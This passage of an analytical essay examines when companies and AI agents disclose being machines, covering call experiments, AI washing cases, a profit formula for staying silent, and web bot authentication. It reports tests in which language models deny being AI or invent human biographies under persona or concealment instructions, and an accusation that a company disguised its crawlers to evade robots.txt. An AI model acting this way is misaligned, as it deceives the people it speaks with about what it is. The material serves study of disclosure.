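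The researchers tested this using the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. They compared companies followed by financial analysts with technical backgrounds, who they assumed were more likely to use AI, with companies that had no such analysts. In data from early 2021 to the end of 2023, the two groups' forecasting followed similar paths until the launch, after which managers in the first group issued fewer forecasts, a drop equal to 19.8% of the sample average. The drop was larger among companies with foreign operations, whose affairs might be harder for an AI to interpret.

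The decline is large, but its cause is uncertain. The researchers support their assumption about analysts partly with a survey in which 46% of workers with science and engineering degrees used generative AI at work, compared with 40% of those with business, economics or communication degrees. That gap is small for explaining such a large decline. Companies with technical analysts may also have had more reason to worry about how AI would affect their business, which would make their managers more reluctant to forecast. The researchers acknowledge this problem.

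The mechanism could also affect phone calls. Suppose the tire shop uses software that answers calls and sends the owner a summary. If the summary sometimes describes a human caller as an AI, she loses part of her discount and the owner learns to trust the description less. A machine that discloses what it is then gains little by doing so, while the summary may not mention that a silent caller is a machine. A signature that the receiving software can check avoids most of this, because the software doesn't have to interpret a sentence.

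### What companies tell investors about AI

Companies often volunteer to investors that they use AI. Cao, Liu and colleagues searched the annual filings of US public companies for AI-related terms and had ChatGPT classify the 400 words on either side of each one (*What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI*, CLS Blue Sky Blog). The share of companies that mentioned AI rose from 2.36% in 2010 to 20.02% in 2023, and it has almost certainly risen further since.

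Many of these companies seem to have been describing real AI activity, since companies with more AI-skilled employees were more likely to mention AI. Mirova's *Information in Disclosing Emerging Technologies, Evidence from AI Disclosure*, an investment firm's summary of the same research, reports that sales rose by 16% and employment by 13.9% in the year after a disclosure. But younger and more highly valued companies mentioned AI more, and they might have grown quickly anyway.

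Some companies exaggerate their use of AI, a practice regulators call "AI washing". In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the SEC a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI.

Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at restaurant drive-throughs. In a January 2025 order, the SEC found that Presto had misled investors by claiming that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, when the vast majority of orders had needed human help. The SEC did not fine Presto, citing the company's cooperation and finances.

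That April, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors. He had raised more than $42 million by telling them that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the indictment, workers in the Philippines and elsewhere made the purchases by hand.

A person would struggle to pose as a machine in conversation, but Nate's investors saw only completed purchases, which look the same whether a person or a machine makes them. Financial auditors don't routinely test claims of automation, because their job is to check the accounts. So a claim that a machine does the work is believable when it loses business for whoever makes it, but not when it attracts more money from investors.

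### Investors and customers

Suppose a company moves half its customer calls to an AI agent. Investors may expect lower wage costs and bid up the shares, while some customers may want a person and go elsewhere. If the company had to tell both groups the same thing, it would disclose the agent when the gain from investors exceeded the loss from customers. In practice, it can praise its AI in the annual report without mentioning it to callers. The report is public, but few customers read it before they call.

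Companies can also exaggerate more easily when they send investors and customers separate messages. Verrecchia describes research in which a manager's statement is more credible when it reaches two audiences that want different things. If Presto had needed to tell every diner that no human was involved, and diners disliked that, the claim would have hurt Presto, and investors would have had more reason to believe it. A rule requiring companies to tell customers about their AI agents could therefore help investors too.

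Rivals also read these reports. Smith distinguishes news that helps only the company from news that also reveals a profitable opportunity to competitors. A company that announces that its AI agent has halved the cost of a call may attract imitators. In one model he describes, a company worried about new competitors discloses good news if they are likely to enter the market anyway, but may hide it if they would enter because of the news. When AI phone agents were new, companies therefore had a reason to keep quiet about successful ones. Now that any company can buy one, rivals learn little from such an announcement.

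A company can therefore be open with investors and competitors about its AI agents while its customers remain unaware of them. Even if the report states that AI handles half of all calls, a customer who reads it learns that m is 0.5 but still can't tell whether a particular call is with a person.

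## Sales and service calls made by machines

Whether a company has its AI agent tell people on calls that it is a machine depends largely on the disclosure penalty. The tire shop's penalty was based on assumed discounts, but researchers have measured real penalties by having machines phone people and announce themselves at the start of randomly chosen calls.

### A loan offer

The largest measured penalty for disclosure comes from an experiment now mainly of historical interest. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to have either a human or a chatbot call them with a highly structured offer to renew a loan. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves as machines sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. When the chatbot said it was a machine before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

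For every 100 renewals sold by the chatbot that didn't disclose it was a machine, an inexperienced employee would have sold about 25 and the chatbot that did disclose it about 20. The chatbot was equally competent in both cases, but customers who knew it was a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Hang-ups alone don't explain the loss, because the result held when the researchers accounted for them. The tire shop's assumed discounts, $80 for a human and $20 for a machine, imply a similar loss of 75%.

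The loss was smaller when the chatbot identified itself later in the call, and among customers who had used AI before. Far more people have used AI now than in 2019, so the loss has probably shrunk. But people who are used to chatbots they chose to open may not welcome an unexpected sales call from one any more than before.

### Loads for truck drivers

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches drivers with loads. A voice chatbot phoned each driver, described a route and asked whether he could take the load. If he asked about pay, it told him someone would discuss the price later. One group first heard that the caller was the company's AI customer service.

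The announcement reduced responses by 11.1 percentage points from a baseline of about 85%, according to the online appendix by Xu and colleagues. The paper's abstract gives this drop as "around 11%", but the platform lost about 13% of the drivers who would otherwise have responded. UNC Kenan-Flagler, Xu's business school, says these drivers hung up.

The platform may still not have lost any business. About 35% of drivers who heard the plain, unannounced chatbot said they intended to take the load, and the announcement made no detectable difference to that share. The drivers who hung up were probably mostly people who would have said no. The platform also offers each order to around ten drivers, so it can tolerate losing a few. The estimate doesn't rule out a loss of up to about 7% of willing drivers, and a driver who says he is willing may still not take the load. Even so, the penalty was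 far smaller than in the loan experiment.

Xu and colleagues also tried making the chatbot sound more human, with interjections such as "mm-hmm" and fillers such as "so, um". The table shows changes in percentage points compared with the plain chatbot whose calls didn't disclose that it was a machine.

| What drivers heard | Drivers who responded | Drivers who intended to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, plain speech | −11.1 | no clear change |
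| No announcement, fillers | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| No announcement, fillers and interjections | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Announcement, fillers and interjections | no clear change | +15.0 |

The last two rows differ only in the announcement, which lowered the response rate by 5.5 percentage points, about 6%, and again had no clear effect on acceptance. Humanlike speech therefore halved the loss of responses. Xu and colleagues think this speech made drivers trust the chatbot more, and drivers did give more information to the versions with fillers.

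The humanlike speech may also have made the announcement easier to miss. The Chinese phrase in the script literally means "intelligent customer service", and in the sample recordings the chatbot then called itself "the dispatcher". A driver who was half listening and heard a few "uh"s could easily have assumed he was talking to a person. If so, weaker disclosure explains part of the smaller penalty.

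Both experiments used older technology. The truck study appeared in January 2026, but the platform had finished the experiment and adopted the humanlike speech by mid-December 2022. A University of Cologne trial, *Justification for AI Use* (2025), planned to test different introductions on customer-service calls handled entirely by an AI voice system. Its results would give a more current picture of how much the wording matters.

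### Interviews, debts and web chats

Several newer studies compare human staff with a machine that people know is a machine. They show whether an openly artificial agent can do the job, but they can't measure the disclosure penalty because none includes a similar machine that doesn't disclose what it is.

A voice agent that discloses it is an AI can do as well as a human in job interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied about 67,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Some applicants were interviewed by a human recruiter and others by a voice agent called Anna AI, which immediately told them that it was an AI and that a human would make the hiring decision. Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human. The AI group was also more likely to start the job and to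 stay for at least a month. The paper's 2026 version adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

Recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Transcripts suggest that it did better because it covered more of the required topics and drew out more of the information recruiters wanted. Only 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. That is a rough estimate of how many left because of the announcement, although some of them might have recognized the AI and left anyway.

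A third group could choose their interviewer, and 78% picked the AI. The AI phoned applicants who were slow to choose, explained how it worked and then asked for their choice, which may have raised the share. Still, many applicants seem to have wanted a machine, possibly with good reason. In a follow-up survey, 3.30% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by humans. An employer with applicants like these could gain by advertising its AI interviewer.

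These results come from people who wanted something from the caller and knew a human would decide whether they got it. Jabarian also became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment firm after the study ended.

Debt collectors have a harder task because they ask people to give up money. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender whose AI callers had a synthetic voice that people easily recognized as artificial. Some borrowers were randomly assigned to either AI or human callers for the first days after a missed payment. By the fifth day, the AI's collections trailed the humans' by 12% of the overdue amount. Human callers then took over from the AI and nearly closed the gap, but a shortfall of 0.8% remained on day 30 and hardly shrank over the next 11 months.

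Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI than on a human caller in the first ten seconds. But in the first call they answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. If so, a tire shop owner who knew he had promised software a price of $560 might feel freer to raise it when the driver arrived. However, some of the shortfall probably reflects the AI's poor conversation, since it sorted whatever borrowers said into seven categories and gave scripted replies.

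In web chat, an AI that identifies itself may sell as well as people do. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, reports a trial of Javo, a sales agent made by his own company. On 20 websites with staffed chat, visitors were randomly offered either the site's own staff or Javo, which introduced itself as "an AI shopping assistant". Among visitors who used the chat, 11.26% of those with Javo bought, booked or became a qualified lead, compared with 11.20% of those with human staff. This comparison would miss any visitors who disliked the AI label and left without typing anything.

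A conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with a person. At that price, a company could lose many sales by disclosing that its agent is a machine and still prefer the agent to a human employee. But the saving is no reason to disclose, because an agent that doesn't disclose costs just as little.

Drivers and applicants had signed up for work, and the website visitors were already shopping, so they all had a reason to continue whether they were dealing with a person or a machine. Borrowers behind on their payments had every reason to end the call. The loan renewals don't fully fit this pattern, since Choi and colleagues describe the offer as attractive, and the studies also differ in date, country and software quality. The most reasonable reading is that disclosure does little harm to the deployer's results when the person wants what the agent is calling about, but may still do a lot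 of harm when the agent has to persuade them.

### Trust after disclosure and after exposure

Sales from a single call don't measure what the customer will think of the company afterwards. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) report 13 experiments on trust, with more than 5,000 participants by their university's count. In all 13, people who disclosed that they had used AI in their work were trusted less. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three examples: students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

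Trust fell even when the disclosure specified that AI had only proofread the text, or that a human had reviewed the result. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Deployers therefore can't rely on a phrase like "human-supervised" to prevent the loss of trust, and a mandate wouldn't prevent it either. People who liked technology and thought AI was accurate lost less trust, but still lost some.

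Trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use. Schilke calls exposure by a third party "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". These experiments involved people who got help from AI, such as a job applicant with a cover letter, and people might react differently to a machine that makes the whole call. But exposure is likely to be worse than disclosure for phone calls too, since the customer learns both that the caller was a machine and that the company didn't tell him.

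### When silence pays

A deployer that cares only about profit can weigh these outcomes. Let H be its profit if it stays silent and nobody finds out, D its profit if it discloses, and E its profit if it stays silent and is exposed. If the chance of exposure is p, silence pays when its average profit is higher than D:

(1 − p)H + pE > D

Rearranging gives H − D > p(H − E), so silence pays when:

p < (H − D) / (H − E)

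The top of the fraction is the disclosure penalty, and the bottom is what the deployer loses if it is caught. If H is 100 and exposure only wipes out the profit on the call, E is 0. If the customer also complains, demands a refund and takes future business elsewhere, E might be −300. The table assumes that each measured loss is an equal loss of profit.

| Measured loss from disclosing | Silence pays below this chance of exposure if E = 0 | If E = −300 |
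|---|---|---|
| Loan renewals: 80% of purchases | 80% | 20% |
| Truck loads, plain speech: 13% of responses | 13% | 3% |
| Truck loads, humanlike speech: 6% of responses | 6% | 1.5% |
| Truck loads: no clear loss of willing drivers | about 0% | about 0% |

The last row matters most to a freight platform that earns money from loads rather than conversations. On that measure, the platform had almost no reason to leave the machine's involvement undisclosed, even if nobody would ever find out.

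If a deployer loses less by being exposed than by disclosing, the threshold rises above 100% and the deployer does better to stay silent, however likely exposure is. This was probably true of the calls about the price of Guinness. A publican might have hung up if he had heard at the start that Rachel was a machine. The one who learned it later found it funny, and he had already given his price.

Estimates of the actual chance of exposure are rough. In Invoca's *AI in Customer Experience* (2026), a vendor's survey of 700 buyers, 37% said they had at some time realized only afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. This is a share of people, so converting it to the share of calls used in the formula requires assuming how many undisclosed AI agents each person had talked to. The 37% would correspond to a chance of about 9% per conversation if each person had talked to five, or about 2%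 if each had talked to 20.

With a chance between 2% and 9%, the loan seller would profit from staying silent in either column. The freight platform, judged by responses to the plain chatbot, would profit from silence if E were 0, but could gain or lose if E were −300. The chance may be even lower now that agents are harder to recognize. Twilio, which sells communications software, reports that 75% of consumers thought they could spot an AI agent in a text chat, but 90% failed when tested.

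### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula treats each call as a separate risk, but one exposure can reveal thousands of calls. If one call in 1,000 reaches someone who will publicize it, a deployer that makes 3,000 calls has a 95% chance of reaching at least one such person. In Australia, a voice assistant calling itself "Daniel" tried to sell property to a journalist shortly before a live radio broadcast. The journalist said Daniel didn't initially disclose that it was an AI or that it was recording the call, according to ADM+S, an Australian research center on automated decision-making.

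Exposure may hurt someone other than the deployer. If the tire shop owner learns that software negotiated him down to $560, he can be cold to the driver when she turns up, or refuse to fit the tires at that price. The calling service that wrote the script has already earned its fee. For a seller that uses disposable phone numbers and changes its name every few months, E is close to 0 whatever its customers think. Fines would lower E, but only for deployers that somebody can find.

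H also falls as receivers become more suspicious of callers who don't identify themselves, and the threshold falls with it. The loan experiment measured the penalty when customers had little reason to be suspicious.

D is uncertain too, because experiments usually measure it over a single call. At the Chinese lender, borrowers who first heard from an AI were 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of the next 12 monthly payments. Talking to a recognizable machine seems to have damaged their relationship with the lender, so results from the first call may understate what a deployer loses by disclosing. In other businesses, a good first call with a machine that discloses what it is might make the next call easier.

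A deployer can also disclose late, or only when asked. In the loan experiment, late disclosure avoided some of the loss, and a company that discloses after the sale leaves little for others to expose. Whether an agent answers truthfully when asked depends on how the underlying model behaves.

Finally, the formula leaves out the counterparty. It counts the $80 that the tire shop owner gave away as part of H, but not as a loss to him.

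### How Google's caller came to announce itself

Google's calling system, Duplex, drew criticism over disclosure before it was released. In May 2018, Google played calls by Duplex at its developer conference. The people who had answered apparently didn't know they were talking to software, which said "ummm" and "aaah" as a person might. Fortune (2018) quoted the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who called the demonstration "horrifying" and objected to both the lack of disclosure and the humanlike noises.

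Within days, Google promised to design the feature "with disclosure built-in" and described what it had shown as an early demonstration. The law doesn't seem to have required disclosure. When testing with real businesses began, Duplex said it was the Google Assistant calling to make a reservation for a client, and added, "This automated call will be recorded." Scientific American reported that Google had hand-picked these businesses and that they knew they were in a test, so they had little need for the disclosure.

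The formula would have predicted Google's decision. The chance of exposure was effectively 100%, since Google had publicized the calls itself. Google also had a lot to lose from a reputation for deceiving people, because it had so many other products. Disclosure probably led few restaurants to hang up on Duplex, because they would lose a booking if they did.

Public criticism persuaded Google to disclose, but few deployers are as visible as Google. A small company selling insurance by phone is unlikely to demonstrate its calls at a conference, and people who dislike being deceived may never learn which company to criticize.

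Google's promise also addressed only one of Tufekci's objections. Fillers like the ones she disliked produced the freight platform's largest gains, so a deployer that must disclose its agent has good reason to make the rest of the call sound as human as possible.

### What deployers do now

Companies and consumers disagree about how often AI agents identify themselves. Twilio found that 81% of brands said their agents do. In Twilio's *Your customers don't hate AI — they hate you lying about it*, only 22% of consumers agreed that brands currently identify an AI agent at the start of a conversation, while 76% thought brands should.

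Neither figure gives the share of calls that begin with disclosure. Customers forget opening sentences, and someone who remembers one agent that didn't disclose may answer "no" for all of them. Companies may know only what the script contains. Twilio accuses them of "trusting a config file and reporting it as an outcome", but it sells software to businesses that use such agents, so it has an interest in presenting the gap as a problem to fix. Still, English restaurants also overstated how often they displayed their hygiene ratings, though by much less than the 59-point gap here.

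Some vendors now include disclosure by default. On August 3, Zeeg, which sells an AI phone bot, announced in *AI agents now disclose themselves at call start* (2026) that new agents would come with a welcome message telling callers they are speaking with an AI. Zeeg says it made the change because callers deserve to know and so that businesses won't have to think about compliance separately, so the law may have influenced the decision as much as customers' preferences did.

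A default like this should increase disclosure, because a busy office manager who sets up a phone bot will often leave the greeting unchanged. It is likely to work best where the disclosure penalty is low. For example, someone who calls a dentist's office to change an appointment has little reason to hang up on a machine that can do it. But businesses can edit the greeting, and those that make unsolicited sales calls have the most to gain from deleting the disclosure.

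## AI models asked whether they are human

A business can delete a disclosure from its phone greeting, but it has less control over how a developer trains the model. If the developer trained the model to disclose that it is an AI when asked, the tire shop owner could find out by asking, whatever the calling service preferred. In March 2026, Gausen and colleagues proposed this approach, calling it "disclosure by design", and tested how close existing models came to it.

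### The proposal

Under the proposal, a deployer can give the model a name, a job and a personality, but can't change its answer to a direct question about whether it is human. A model may answer yes to "Are you a maths tutor?" or even "Are you my girlfriend?", because software can fill those roles, but it may not answer yes to "Are you a human?" An evasive answer doesn't count as disclosure. Developers could train the model to behave this way, or attach a classifier that recognizes the question and corrects the reply.

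Gausen and colleagues also considered a fixed phrase, such as "AI alert", that would make any model identify itself. They rejected it because people would have to know the phrase, it would protect non-English speakers less, and anyone who wanted to remove the behavior would know which input to train against.

### What the models answered

The researchers tested six text models, two of them also by voice. They asked each model 20 versions of the question under 35 sets of instructions and repeated each combination ten times. The instructions fell into four groups: a plain assistant, a simple persona such as a 20-year-old called Jane, a persona told to stay in character, and a persona told to conceal that it was an AI.

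In June, a larger test from the same institute, *RealityTest* (2026), used questions written or spoken by 784 people in 49 countries and five languages. It covered 17 text models and six speech models, then tested the three best of each type under different instructions.

| Deployer's instructions | March test, six text models | June test, best six models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant, or no role | Near 100% disclosed for most | 75–91% |
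| A persona or job | Under 50% for most | 52–78% |
| Stay in character | Lower still | Lower still |
| Conceal being an AI | Below 1.5% for all | 3–27% |

Many of these models are no longer current. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, which was in both tests, from ChatGPT in February 2026, though its *Model Release Notes* listed no change for businesses that use the model through their own software. Newer models don't reliably disclose more often. When *RealityTest* gave models a role without mentioning disclosure, GPT-4o disclosed in 13% of replies to direct questions and GPT-5.1 in 86%, but Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed in 66%, compared with 92% for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Google's models had some of the lowest rates in both text and speech, even though Google's own calling service announces itself on every call.

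The six speech models disclosed that they were AI in 10% to 57% of replies. The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model, especially in speech. Someone who gets a vague answer from a caller might therefore get a clearer one by asking again in different words.

Models also disclosed much less often in scenarios built around scams and other deception than in customer service, although neither set of instructions mentioned disclosure. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested three commercial models that were told to keep up a human persona. Each model answered five questions, 20 times apiece, and none ever disclosed that it was an AI, even when the question included the objection that deceiving people with AI is unethical.

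### A job title can be enough

A deployer can suppress disclosure without meaning to. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested 16 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He asked the models about their expertise, starting with how they had acquired their knowledge, but never asked directly whether they were AI. He counted as disclosure any acknowledgment that they were software or lacked human experience.

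With no persona, or as a plain AI assistant, the models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of replies. With a professional persona, the average fell to 36.2%. It was 60.1% for a financial advisor and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon, and some replies in the neurosurgeon persona described made-up medical school and residency training. The persona instructions differed in more than profession, so the gap between professions may come partly from the neurosurgeon's more elaborate biography. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge being AI more often than smaller ones.

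These personas gave the models a human career, so Diep had partly asked for a career story. But a business could easily write the same kind of instruction to make its agent sound competent. The calling service might describe its agent as a negotiator with 20 years in the car trade, and the agent might then tell the tire shop owner about those years.

Disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6% when Diep added one sentence telling the neurosurgeon persona to answer honestly if asked about its true nature. A general instruction to prioritize honesty raised it only to 26.2%. The specific instruction didn't work on every model, and it helps only when deployers want disclosure. When Gausen and colleagues combined a similar instruction with an order to conceal, disclosure stayed below 25%.

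### What developers promise

Anthropic has published a rule close to disclosure by design. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the company's model, Claude, to be helpful without being deceptive. In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic tells Claude never to deceive a human into thinking they are talking with a person, and to "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", even while playing another AI character. A deployer can therefore rename Claude but can't have it pass for human. The ban on deception also seems to apply when nobody asks. It would probably rule out the pint-price caller's line about coming in for "a wee drink", even if the bartender hadn't asked anything.

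OpenAI gives deployers more freedom. In the October 27 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI tells its models not to mislead users, developers or third parties by lying or by withholding something that would materially change their understanding. This rule would seem to protect the tire shop owner, but it is a default, and the deployer or user can override it with an explicit instruction. A persona alone shouldn't override it, because OpenAI doesn't allow implicit overrides of this default. OpenAI's summaries of two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, mention no change to the rule.

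In the closest example in that document, a deployer doesn't want users to know which model its bot, Fred, runs on, and OpenAI approves a reply in which Fred claims not to be sure. Fred calls itself a bot, so the example doesn't show OpenAI approving a claim to be human. OpenAI adds that a deployer who uses a model's output to mislead people may be breaking its usage policies, which makes this a contractual duty for the deployer instead of a requirement on the model's behavior.

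One of those contracts, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), required chatbots and other automated systems to tell users that they were dealing with an AI. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* prohibits using the agent to deceive others for financial gain or to impersonate people without consent. A contract can apply to deployers even if nobody asks their AI whether it is human, but the developer has to notice the violation, and the person who was deceived often can't report it.

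In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI defends giving deployers latitude partly by arguing that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". Like the case for unraveling, this argument fails when customers don't know they are dealing with a machine. A customer who is refused too many requests can take his business elsewhere, but one who takes the chatbot for a person doesn't know he has a reason to leave.

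Publishing a rule also doesn't ensure that models follow it. OpenAI concedes that its production models don't yet fully follow its document. In *RealityTest*, Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI nearly 90% of the time when it had no assigned role, but less than 5% of the time when its instructions forbade disclosure. A deployer could therefore nearly always stop the model from disclosing. The test counts evasion as failure, so these figures don't show how often Claude falsely denied being an AI.

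### When the user already knows

An AI model that discloses what it is only when asked doesn't interrupt role-play before then. But a user talking to a fictional pirate in a companion app may ask him, as part of the story, whether he is human.

Gausen and colleagues would have the model break character whenever it is directly asked whether it is human or AI. Anthropic's rule depends on whether the user sincerely wants to know, which suits fiction better but leaves the model to judge sincerity. The model may misjudge this, particularly when the deployer supplies the context. In Diep's experiment, telling models that they were "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon cut disclosure from 22.7% to 12.4%. A calling service could also describe its sales calls to the model as role-play, even though the people it calls have not agreed to that.

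*RealityTest* includes companion apps among the settings where people become unsure whether they are talking to an AI, because someone who knew at the start may grow less certain over time. An unnecessary "yes, I'm an AI" briefly interrupts the story, while a false answer could do much more harm to a confused user. That favors the stricter rule, perhaps with an exception when the user, and not the deployer, has asked the model to stay in character.

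### Most people don't ask

Even people who want to know whether they're talking to a human often don't ask directly. *RealityTest* described a conversation to each participant and asked what they would say next to find out. Only 31% of the responses were direct questions. Another 18% were questions about the other party's life ("Are you married?"), 11% set a test such as a video call, and 3% used a trick that works on AI systems. The remaining 37% didn't probe at all, sometimes because the participant had misunderstood the task and sometimes because they would rather leave or check another way.

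Direct questions were rarer in dating scenarios, probably because a real match might take offense. For a similar reason, a shop owner may not want to ask a paying customer whether she is a robot.

The proposal has a gap when questions are indirect. Gausen and colleagues treat questions about a persona as questions about role, so a model could follow their rule and still answer "Yes, eleven years" to someone trying to find out whether it was human by asking if it was married. Requiring disclosure after every personal question would close the gap but make most role-play impossible.

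A rough calculation shows how much depends on the people asking. Let s be the share of counterparties who suspect a machine, q the share of those who ask directly, and d the share of direct questions that get a truthful answer. The share who learn the truth by asking is:

s × q × d

If one person in five suspects a machine, q is 31%, and d is 92%, the highest rate in the June test, about 5.7% of counterparties find out. With a model that always disclosed when asked, 6.2% would find out, or 31% if everyone suspected. The true figures could be higher because some people would ask a second time and some indirect questions would expose the machine. But q could also be lower, because the participants had instructions to find out, unlike people in ordinary conversations.

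Better answers therefore can't replace an opening announcement, and neither can a law that requires an answer only on request. Public warnings about AI callers might do more than further training, because they could raise both s and q.

### Deployers who prefer silence

A developer's commitment helps most with deployers who haven't thought about disclosure. An office manager who gives a phone bot a friendly name and a job probably doesn't intend it to deny being a machine, and training can prevent the denial without any effort from her. The tests suggest that this kind of accidental concealment is common.

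For deployers who benefit from not disclosing AI use, a model's commitment not to claim to be human matters only if they can't override it. If no model would say "I'm human," a person could prove she was human by saying it. The claim would then be believable on phone calls, as disclosure theory requires.

That proof weakens if even a few machines can still lie. In the earlier example, when half of the tire shop's callers were machines, a machine earned $30 more by passing for human than by admitting it was a machine. Now suppose the owner asks every caller, and nine in ten machines follow their developers' rule and admit what they are. About 91% of the callers who say they are human are telling the truth, so he gives everyone who says so about $75 off. Human callers are much better off, but each machine that still lies now gains about $55 by doing so. A deployer therefore gains more from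 a model without the rule as more developers enforce it.

Open-weight models make it easy to find a model that will not disclose that it is an AI. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can keep a classifier on it, monitor for abuse and close a deployer's account. A deployer that has downloaded the parameters can remove the classifier or retrain the model, and the developer has no account to close. Disclosure by design can therefore bind deployers only while the developer controls the model. Even then, a voice agent's audio often passes through the deployer's own software, which could end the call when it detects that someone has asked whether the agent is human.

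Strong training to disclose would still make concealment more deliberate. At present, a model may deny being an AI because someone gave it a human name such as Jane. If it would do so only after an explicit order or retraining, either would be evidence of intent, and the deployer would find it harder to call the denial an accident.

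## Agents that browse and buy on websites

When an AI agent requests a page from a website, the site's software immediately serves the page, charges for it, asks for more proof or refuses, and no person asks whether the agent is human. Site owners often publish the rules for these responses, so an agent's developer can find out how the site treats agents that identify themselves before deciding whether to have the agent do so, whereas a caller has to guess how a tire shop owner will react.

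### How a site recognizes a visitor

A request to a website normally includes a user-agent line, a short text that names the visiting software. The software's developer can put any name in this line, and the site can't check it. Even ordinary browsers include each other's names so that older sites will work. Chrome's line, for example, also contains "Mozilla" and "Safari".

Many sites use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors, by name, to stay off certain pages. Compliance is voluntary, and a site can't single out a visitor that has no name of its own. Amazon had this problem in September 2026 with Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. According to *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026), Muse had no user-agent name for Amazon to list.

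Network addresses are harder to fake, because the site sends its reply to the address the request came from. A developer can publish the addresses its agents use, and the site can check requests against that list. This works when the agent runs on the developer's servers. If the agent runs in a browser on the user's computer, its requests come from the same address as the user's own.

### A signed request, step by step

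A cryptographic signature identifies an agent wherever it runs. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the subject called Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the group's current design. Suppose OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent wants to see the tire shop's online price list:

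1. OpenAI creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which checks them, in a directory at a standard web address.
2. The agent writes its request and adds a line, called Signature-Agent, that gives the location of the directory.
3. It lists the parts of the request that the signature will cover, such as the shop's domain name and the Signature-Agent line. It adds the current time, an expiry time and a label for the key.
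4. OpenAI's software uses the private key to compute a signature from all of this, and the agent sends it with the request.
5. The shop's server, or a company that filters traffic for the shop, fetches the public key from the directory or uses a saved copy.
6. The server checks the signature against the request. The check fails if anyone has changed a covered part or signed with a different key.
7. The shop applies its own rule for agents from OpenAI.

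A valid signature proves that somebody with OpenAI's private key recently signed a request meant for this shop. An eavesdropper who copied the request could send it again until the signature expired, unless the agent included a one-time number and the shop refused to accept the same number twice.

The signature doesn't prove who the user is, whether she approved a purchase or whether the agent will behave well. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card on which a developer can state an agent's identity, its purpose and how often it will send requests, but a site still has to decide whether to believe the developer.

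A larger problem for unraveling is that people who use ordinary browsers don't sign their requests, so a missing signature doesn't distinguish an agent from a person. As on the phone, humans would need to prove they are human for unraveling to work.

The standard is also late. A blog post on the protocol, *web-bot-auth*, gives April 30, 2026 as the working group's target for submitting its specifications, but Meunier and Major's document was still a draft in September. Of the 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. That count predates Muse, and more agents may sign now.

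### Cloudflare's accusation

Cloudflare filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites. In August 2025 it accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising some of its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Cloudflare published its evidence in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025).

Cloudflare set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, used robots.txt to tell all bots to stay out, and then asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity answered with details of their content. Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from software identified as Perplexity's. It attributed another 3 to 6 million requests a day to Perplexity, but these were identified as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser and used addresses outside Perplexity's published list. If Cloudflare was right, Perplexity didn't identify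 itself in 11% to 23% of its requests. Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, which read robots.txt and stopped.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed the 3 to 6 million requests to it. It said they were unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud browser for AI agents that Perplexity used only occasionally. It also argued that an agent fetching a page because a user has just asked for it is different from a crawler collecting pages in bulk.

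The second argument is somewhat persuasive, since asking an assistant to read one page is much like opening it oneself. But it only gives software a reason to ignore robots.txt, not to identify itself as Chrome. The dispute over BrowserBase is harder for outsiders to resolve, and signatures wouldn't have resolved it, because Perplexity could sign every request it admits to and still be unable to prove that the others weren't its own.

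Cloudflare acted on its conclusion without a court ruling, removing Perplexity from its list of verified bots and introducing ways to block the disputed traffic. The accusation was still in its blog feed in April 2026. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in crawlers identifying themselves. A month before the accusation, it had begun letting websites charge AI companies for crawling, which a site can't do if it mistakes the crawler for a person using Chrome.

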